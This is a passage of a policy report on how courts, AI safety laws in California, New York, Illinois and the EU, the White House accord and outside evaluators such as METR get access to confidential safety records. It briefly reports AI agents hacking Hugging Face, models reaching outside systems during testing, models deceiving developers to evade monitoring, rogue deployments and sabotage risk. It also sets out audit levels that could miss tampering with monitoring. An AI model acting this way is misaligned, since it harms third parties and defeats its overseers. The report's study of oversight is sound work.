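A neutral administrator ran the computers, and the guards came from a separate company. Visitors took notes in bound notebooks with numbered pages. If they wanted to analyze the code with a software tool, they had to tell Toyota five business days ahead and give it a copy of any tool that wasn't on the market. These disclosures could reveal something about the visitors' strategy, but the order denied Toyota access to their work.

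The published version of the order blacks out most of the other rules for the room, so outsiders can't fully judge whether they were reasonable.

### Two reviews of Toyota's software

Two teams of outside experts examined Toyota's code and reached different conclusions. Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with electronics and software. The throttle controls how much air reaches the engine, and therefore its power. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA engineers whether a fault in this system could make a car speed up on its own.

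According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software team studied the 2005 Camry from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers that Toyota supplied. The team agreed not to remove any code or design documents. It also encrypted its own analysis tools and results, since they were on Toyota's machines.

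Toyota held several meetings a day with NASA's investigators, flew in specialists from Japan and answered more than 100 formal requests. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the investigators had "unrestricted access" to the source code. They examined more than 280,000 lines and found no path by which the software would open the throttle wide. But they warned that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex software is free of errors.

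The second review was for people suing Toyota. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that controls machines, explains its origins in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013). From January 2012, he led a team of seven engineers who read the code in a secure room near his home in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consulting firm critical of Toyota, says the room had five cubicles. Guards made sure nobody wore a belt or watch, or carried paper in or out.

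Barr presented the findings in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma trial about a crash in September 2007. Jean Bookout's Camry had sped down a highway exit ramp and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, explains how the software could have caused this. The engine computer runs 24 programs called tasks. One of them, called "Task X" in the slides to hide its real name, calculates how far to open the throttle and runs most of the safety checks for faults. If a corrupted bit in memory stops Task X, another task can keep the throttle open at the last setting, and the safety checks that should catch this have stopped too.

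In a test of this failure, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90. If the driver was already pressing the brake, even lightly, when the task stopped, the remaining safety check did not work until the driver fully released the brake, which few drivers would do in a runaway car.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for | The regulator | People suing Toyota |
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
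| Place | Offices controlled by Toyota | A guarded room in Maryland |
| Code for the separate monitoring chip | Not provided | Reviewed |
| Conclusion about the software | No cause found, but not ruled out | Defects could cause unintended acceleration, and probably caused the *Bookout* crash |
| What became public | Redacted reports | Slides and trial testimony, but not the full expert report |

Barr's team had more time, but it also checked things that NASA had accepted from Toyota. Toyota told NASA that the software used at most 41% of a memory area called the stack, which can corrupt other data if it overflows. Barr calculated 94%, not counting some functions that could add more. Toyota also told NASA that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect flipped bits, but the 2005 Camry's did not. NASA never received the code for the monitoring chip, a backup meant to catch the main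 processor's errors. Toyota didn't have that code either, because a supplier had written it.

In AI audits, a company's cooperation can make an inspection faster without making it more reliable. Auditors need enough time and access to test the company's most important answers, including those about parts that a supplier made.

Barr's evidence calls for caution because the plaintiffs hired him, and it is stronger on what the software could do than on what caused this crash. He acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyer thought the verdict also rested on Bookout's long skid marks, which showed that she had been braking. IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota's Sudden Unintended Acceleration Flap Won't Die* reports that, before the trial, a National Research Council committee had agreed with NHTSA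 that electronic throttles were not to blame. Engineers kept arguing after the trial. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one commenter said the trial had shown plausible ways for the software to cause acceleration but no direct link to the accident.

### What the public learned about Toyota

The government published NASA's findings on February 8, 2011, in a form that was hard to check. The US Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer who said the team had found no evidence that electronic faults caused large accelerations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, declaring that "the verdict is in", according to The Legal Examiner, a law blog. NASA's own warning did not support so firm a conclusion. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA's redactions made it extremely difficult for independent experts to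 work out how the investigators had reached their conclusions.

A research company, Quality Control Systems, then requested the full reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Safety Research & Strategies reports that NHTSA released versions with fewer redactions but still withheld some material. *A Detailed Electronic Mechanism for Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Belt, 2012) describes reading some of the passages that were still blacked out by copying them into a Word document.

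Toyota had refused to give the plaintiffs unredacted copies, according to The Legal Examiner, but Selna's order let the plaintiffs' approved experts read the passages hidden from the public, under the same rules that applied to the source code.

Barr's findings became public mainly because one case went to trial. His team issued its first expert reports in summer 2012, and Toyota settled the lawsuits those reports supported. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury became the first to hear about the software defects. It found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

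Even the trial record is inconsistent about what is secret. The number of tasks in the software is hidden in both the draft transcript quoted by Safety Research & Strategies and NASA's published appendix, but Barr's slides give it as 24.

### Training data and chat logs at OpenAI

AI lawsuits now use similar rooms. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in San Francisco agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would provide a computer without internet access in a secure room at its office. Visitors would sign a confidentiality agreement and a log, and leave their phones, cameras and computers outside. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

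The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI in New York, searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, its lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results from one of the machines, after the plaintiffs' side had searched for more than 150 hours. OpenAI blamed a system change that the plaintiffs had requested. Either way, an inspector who works on the company's computers needs a protected backup of their results.

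The news organizations also wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search them itself. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough privacy.

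These terms could be adapted for internal safety documents, but a copyright plaintiff has little right to see such documents because discovery covers only material relevant to the case. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would have a much better claim to the developer's incident logs and test results. But it could sue only after the harm had happened, so discovery is a poor way to check a model before release.

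### Leaks, memory and sealed findings

People do break protective orders, sometimes by accident. In Apple's patent lawsuit against Samsung, Samsung's law firm failed to redact an expert report properly, and the terms of Apple's license with Nokia reached Samsung employees. In 2014, a judge made the firm pay more than $2 million toward Apple's and Nokia's legal costs.

Other breaches are deliberate. In 2006, David Egilman, an expert for patients suing the drug company Eli Lilly, helped the lawyer James Gottstein use a subpoena in an unrelated case to obtain confidential documents about the antipsychotic Zyprexa. Gottstein passed them to a New York Times reporter and others, and the newspaper published articles on what Lilly knew about the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Judge Jack Weinstein ruled in 2007 that the men had schemed to evade the protective order, and he ordered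 the documents returned.

Under the Northern California model, an expert who receives a subpoena from another case must promptly warn the company so it can ask the other court for protection. After any leak, the side responsible must tell the company, try to retrieve the copies and ask whoever received them to sign the undertaking. These steps and the threat of punishment discourage leaks, but they can't undo the harm once a rival has learned a training method.

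Even well-meaning experts can't forget a secret. In 2010, the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, accepted that people may find it hard to set aside what they have learned. It therefore allowed courts to bar a lawyer from patent work when the risk of accidental use outweighs the harm to the side that loses its preferred lawyer. Selna's order went further and forbade anyone from using knowledge of Toyota's code in any other dispute or proceeding. Such a ban is hard to enforce because an engineer may not know where an idea came from. The problem would be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier training methods work for developers or expect to. A temporary ban on working for rivals would protect the secret better, but the experts would want compensation.

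Sealed safety findings are the hardest problem, because the protective order may work exactly as the company intended. Judges have become more willing to question secrecy once documents reach the court file. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), which involved an alleged defect in cars' power systems, the Ninth Circuit held that a company needs compelling reasons to seal documents attached to a motion that is more than loosely connected to the merits of the case. Florida law bars court orders that conceal a public hazard. But most discovery material never reaches the court file, and a settlement can end the case before anyone has to justify keeping it secret.

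Selna's ban on using the knowledge elsewhere, if read literally, would also have stopped an expert from reporting a finding about the code to NHTSA. Judges could avoid this by adding an exception to the order so that experts can report a serious hazard to the regulator in confidence. In the case of the invented report, the plaintiffs' expert could then warn the regulator, without revealing the training method, that the developer's fixes did not work.

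## What do AI laws and commitments let overseers see, and what may companies withhold?

Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require frontier AI developers to write certain safety records in advance, publish some of them and send others to a regulator. Lawsuits, by contrast, usually give access to a company's files only after something has gone wrong. The European Commission has the widest access under these laws because it can demand unredacted documents and test a model itself, while the US states mostly get summaries. Under all of these laws, the developer chooses what to redact from the published version, and outsiders have no right to a review of redactions they suspect are unjustified.

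### What developers must publish in California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. The final version borrows much of California's wording.

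Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply to large developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents.

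A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The danger must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

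A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

The developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

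These grounds suit safety records better than Exemption 4 does. They don't cover confidential commercial information that falls short of a trade secret, so a developer can't redact a test result just because it would drive customers away. The public safety ground also lets the developer withhold the prompts that defeated the safeguards in the invented safety report.

Redaction may matter less than it seems, because the transparency report only has to contain summaries. A developer could describe its dangerous-capability tests in two paragraphs without redacting anything, since it would not have to mention the training method or the price in the supplier's contract.

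Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53 protects only the developer's own trade secrets, which is a problem when a supplier's secret belongs in a document the developer publishes. The developer could argue that another law obliges it to protect the supplier's secret, but it is unclear how much it may then remove. It may break a confidentiality agreement if it redacts too little, and the state may penalize it if it redacts too much.

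### Who compares the two versions?

Neither state appoints anyone to compare the published text with the original. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no express power under SB 53 to demand the unredacted text. The attorney general can sue a large developer whose published document does not comply with the law, and could presumably obtain the original during the lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

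An employee who knew that a redaction hid an embarrassing result rather than a secret could also report it. SB 53 protects employees who make such reports to the attorney general if they are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to give unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped this requirement.

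But the act created an office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, that can impose further reporting requirements. For example, the act says DIGIT could require developers to send it their frameworks. The act's permission to redact applies to documents that developers publish, so DIGIT could arguably request the full framework in private without a new law.

New York is also adding staff to use such records. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new state-backed center at Binghamton University will test advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. If a published test result looks wrong, the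 center has no right to see the notes behind it.

One good reason to leave unredacted records with the developers is that a state office that held every frontier developer's records would be an obvious target for spies and thieves. Officials could avoid that risk and still check the redactions by reading the originals at the company and taking no copies. Without any check, the public has to trust each company's judgment about what to redact, and drug companies asked the European Medicines Agency for far more redactions than it would accept.

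### What the states receive in confidence

Developers send the state two other kinds of record that they don't publish. They must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. This summary could cover a model that the public doesn't yet know about.

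Few incidents would qualify as critical. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The loss of a customer's files in the invented incident log would not normally count, so the developer would not have to report it to the state. For an incident that does qualify, the developer must report only the date, the reason it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may withhold the log itself, including the failed fixes.

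Both states exempt these reports from their disclosure laws. Nobody has to show that a report contains a trade secret or that its release would do harm, and the AI laws don't let the public interest override the exemption. California's legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reasoning fits a report on a theft in progress better than one on a problem the developer fixed two years earlier, but the exemption doesn't expire.

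New York's exemption may have a gap. It covers internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the quarterly summaries aren't exempt. A judge might treat the mismatch as a drafting mistake. Even if the judge doesn't, the general exemption for commercial information in New York's disclosure law could still protect much of the content.

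The exemptions also apply only to the states. Both states may pass incident reports to the federal government, and a federal agency that received one would have to handle requests for it under FOIA.

The public will instead get annual reports with anonymized, combined information about incidents. California's first report is due by January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Because so few companies qualify as large developers, officials may have to keep the descriptions vague so that readers can't guess which company was involved.

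### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Before the signing, the law firm Akerman had observed that California and New York lacked a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks.

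Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish frameworks and to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. In return, the developer can set conditions much like those in a source-code room: it can impose a duty of confidentiality, restrict notes and copies, and require the auditor to read records on the developer's premises.

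The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework and transparency rules. The same section requires redactions to be "necessary", on the same grounds as in California, so a full audit should include checking whether the developer's redactions were justified. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states where someone outside the company will routinely see both the redacted and unredacted versions.

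The auditor cannot order the developer to restore a passage, but must describe any material deviation from the rules and recommend improvements. The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions". The developer makes those redactions after receiving the report, so the auditor cannot check them in advance. The next year's auditor could check them, because the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

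State officials see less than the auditor does. The emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted report, and the developer may still make redactions if they ask for access. If an unredacted audit report or the auditor's working papers reach the state anyway, perhaps through a lawsuit, the act exempts them from disclosure law. It also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, as California and New York do.

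To keep the private auditor independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

The audit also tests only whether the company did what it promised in its framework and met the other requirements of that section, so a company could comply fully with a weak framework. In the invented safety report, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the promised dangerous-capability tests without deciding whether the model was safe to release.

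### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a public regulator the access that Illinois gives a private auditor. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including assessing risks, testing for safety and reporting serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

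Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this, and may ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. This could amount to white-box access, in which the evaluators examine the model's internals as well as its outputs.

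The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the act, including outside experts, to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer therefore can't withhold a training method on the grounds that it is secret, but it could object that the Commission doesn't need the method to check a particular safeguard.

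The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can use it voluntarily to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework much like the American ones, and a "Model Report" for each model with systemic risk. The report explains the developer's risk assessments, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must give the report to the AI Office by the time they release the model, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if it gets an interim report first. Signatories may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security laws require it.

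The public gets much less than the AI Office, which holds the full Model Report and can see exactly what any public summary leaves out. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. This exception is broader than California's for trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and has to show compliance in other ways.

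The first test of these powers may concern incidents that happened before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models had reached outside systems during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

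Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission might have no power to demand the records of an accident with an unreleased model, though it could read a full report on a released one. The American states' quarterly summaries include models in internal use, so they would then cover some risks that the EU act misses.

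Disclosure law does apply to the Commission's copies, because Article 78 requires confidentiality but does not exempt documents from the EU's 2001 regulation on access to its institutions' documents. A journalist could ask for a Model Report, and the Commission would have to consider whether an exception applied, such as those protecting commercial interests or investigations. The journalist could challenge a refusal in the EU's General Court, but winning would be hard because the journalist would normally have to show an overriding public interest without having read the report.

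### The White House accord

The two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not legally binding, though Mascellino reports that President Donald Trump called it morally binding. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Later announcements list SpaceX in place of xAI.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team to check the controls work, and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

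None of the four commitments gives the auditor a right to see particular records. They leave each company to settle in its contract with the auditor whether the auditor may read unredacted test results, inspect a model's internals or interview staff. The contract would also have to cover confidentiality, which the commitments do not address. The commitments name only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report, and they do not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

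Avani Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), published in Fortune, makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, an auditor might agree to examine only a few controls, or might review controls its own firm helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. But the gap is real, and Illinois's law shows how a few sentences on access, payment and financial interests could fill much of it.

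The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies accepted in December. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

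A company that exaggerated its auditor's findings could still violate state law. California already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and New York will from January, although both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Saying nothing about an audit would not violate these prohibitions.

Under *Forsham*, FOIA does not cover the audit reports as long as they stay with the companies. An agency that obtained one could still consider withholding it under Exemption 4.

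### Can anyone contest a redaction?

| Instrument | Main safety records | Who outside the company sees the full version | Who checks redactions | Does disclosure law reach the regulator's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | Not incident reports or internal-use summaries |
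| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Nobody routinely, unless DIGIT makes a rule | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | Not incident reports, and probably not internal-use summaries |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit report | The auditor | The auditor, except for the current audit report | Not incident reports, internal-use summaries, full audit reports or audit papers |
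| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, framework, Model Reports, incident reports | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission can, but need not | Yes, but exceptions may apply |
| White House accord | Reports to a board committee | The auditor may, if the company agrees | Nobody, as publication is not required | The accord requires no government copy |

None of these instruments gives outsiders a right to contest a company's redactions. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law state that they create no private right to sue over violations, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. A reader who thinks a redacted passage contains no trade secret can complain to the attorney general, but nobody is required to investigate the complaint.

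The EU comes closest to letting outsiders challenge what a company withholds from its published version. If the Commission refuses to release its copy, someone who requested it can have a court review the refusal. But the case would concern the Commission's decision, and the company's published version would stay the same.

Under ordinary disclosure law, a commissioner or judge can review a refusal to disclose. The state AI laws provide no such independent review of whether secrecy is justified, which is a step backward. But the public is still better off than before, because these laws make developers publish records that an ordinary request would never have reached.

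The missing step would be easy to add because developers already have to keep the original text and explain each redaction. A legislature could let any reader ask the regulator to compare the published version with the original. An official would read the original on the company's premises and issue a binding order to restore anything the law doesn't protect. The company could appeal before the passage became public. To keep the work manageable, the regulator could limit how many challenges each reader may bring and check a random sample of redactions itself.

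### Bills that would require more audits

A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act, which supporters call RAISE Act 2.0, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The proposal would also give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and could limit the computing power they use. Licensing would answer part of Desai's criticism, because New York could refuse or withdraw a license from an auditor who lacked expertise or independence, whereas Illinois largely leaves that judgment to the developer hiring the auditor.

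An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. A legislative analysis by the State Assembly lists the removal of this requirement among several changes that the bill's backers made to address opponents' concerns.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Illinois has planned for the milder possibility that the federal government adopts its own rules. A developer could comply with the state's act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois officials had approved as a substitute, but they may approve one only if it requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. The accord probably would not qualify in its present form, because it has no rules on what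 the auditor may see or what the company must publish.

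## On what terms do outside auditors enter AI companies, and what could leak?

Outside evaluators already read some of frontier AI developers' confidential safety records, usually at the developer's invitation. The developer can normally remove sensitive details from what the evaluators publish, and some contracts have let it block publication entirely. Developers have good reason to be careful, since one evaluator may hold secrets from several competitors, and attackers have already tried to obtain such secrets.

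### What evaluators see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators had only black-box access in late 2025, so they could send prompts to a model and read its answers, as a customer can. A few collaborations with government institutes also included access to internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer. In tests, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found problems that developers fixed before release.

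Developers usually negotiate each contract with an outside evaluator separately and keep it confidential, and some don't name their evaluators. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. But outsiders know little about the terms for most evaluators, such as Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own.

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage risk is the danger that a model will act on its own in ways that help cause a catastrophe.

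Anthropic did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains how METR checked the redactions. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR considered each redaction's scope, the reason given for it, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the passage affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that one of the four passages removed as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought that releasing any of the five would harm Anthropic somewhat and tell the public little about the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm to itself. California and New York require no such check on the safety documents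 that developers must publish.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible", though it criticized the evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model was not too capable. Five first answered that the model could already replace a junior researcher, or probably could within three months. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

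Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private. The answers made METR's review better informed but harder for others to check, because METR dropped or softened some criticisms for reasons readers can't always see. For example, METR withdrew a criticism about the model's greater willingness to help with AI safety research after Anthropic explained the cause, which METR did not publish.

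For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also examined four competing companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was progressing. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

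Access after an incident can be narrower. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the three investigators had only seven questions to answer, and could not examine earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR has since called for investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months.

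These arrangements are all voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, may request an external review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Who can redact or block the findings?

| Engagement | What the company could remove | Could the evaluators say so? | Could the company stop publication? |
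|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report | Sensitive information | Yes | Yes |
| Four-company pilot | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR did so only if the redaction was highly relevant | No, but it could withdraw before approving any information |
| Investigation at OpenAI | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI or a general statement | It could not suppress the scope and terms |

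Anthropic did not use its veto. After Anthropic's publication review, METR reworded one minor criticism because the original wording revealed too much about how the new model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, at any time, that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants companies to give up such vetoes and keep only the right to redact.

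Evaluators have published serious criticism. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an account of the differences.

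The four-company pilot gave METR more control over the public report but let any participant leave silently. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew because it disliked the findings. METR also admits that some interesting details were omitted without a note. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them.

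Wijk and colleagues began the report on their investigation at OpenAI by stating that the company had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Every evaluator should do this, because it tells readers whether the missing passages matter without revealing them. But the statement doesn't cover the changes they also made to the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Readers can't see a change of emphasis the way they can see a blacked-out line.

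### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these one-off arrangements with an auditing profession. They define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information", on whether developers' safety and security claims are true and whether their systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Several work for groups that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

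They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled and never learn of an internal version with fewer safeguards. The chatbot can also change after the audit if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

The four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how far to trust an audit. The second level includes gray-box access, which lets auditors see part of what happens inside a model.

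| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, selected internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Gray-box access, samples of training logs and data, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
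| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, any staff member | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | All of the above, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. With prompt investment, they thought, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest level 1 audits.

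For the invented safety report, a level 1 auditor could run its own dangerous-capability tests but would take much of the developer's account on trust. At level 2, it could repeat some of the developer's tests and compare the incident log with what employees remember. An auditor might not see the full training method until level 3, so auditors at the first two levels could catch many safety failures without exposing the secret competitors want most.

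To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require audit firms to disclose their financial ties and keep consulting separate from auditing. To protect secrets, auditors might work at the company or on monitored devices, or divide the material so that no single auditor sees all of it. They would also sign confidentiality agreements and be liable for breaches. The secure testing environment would also have to stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, because a company that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them.

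Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full audit report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

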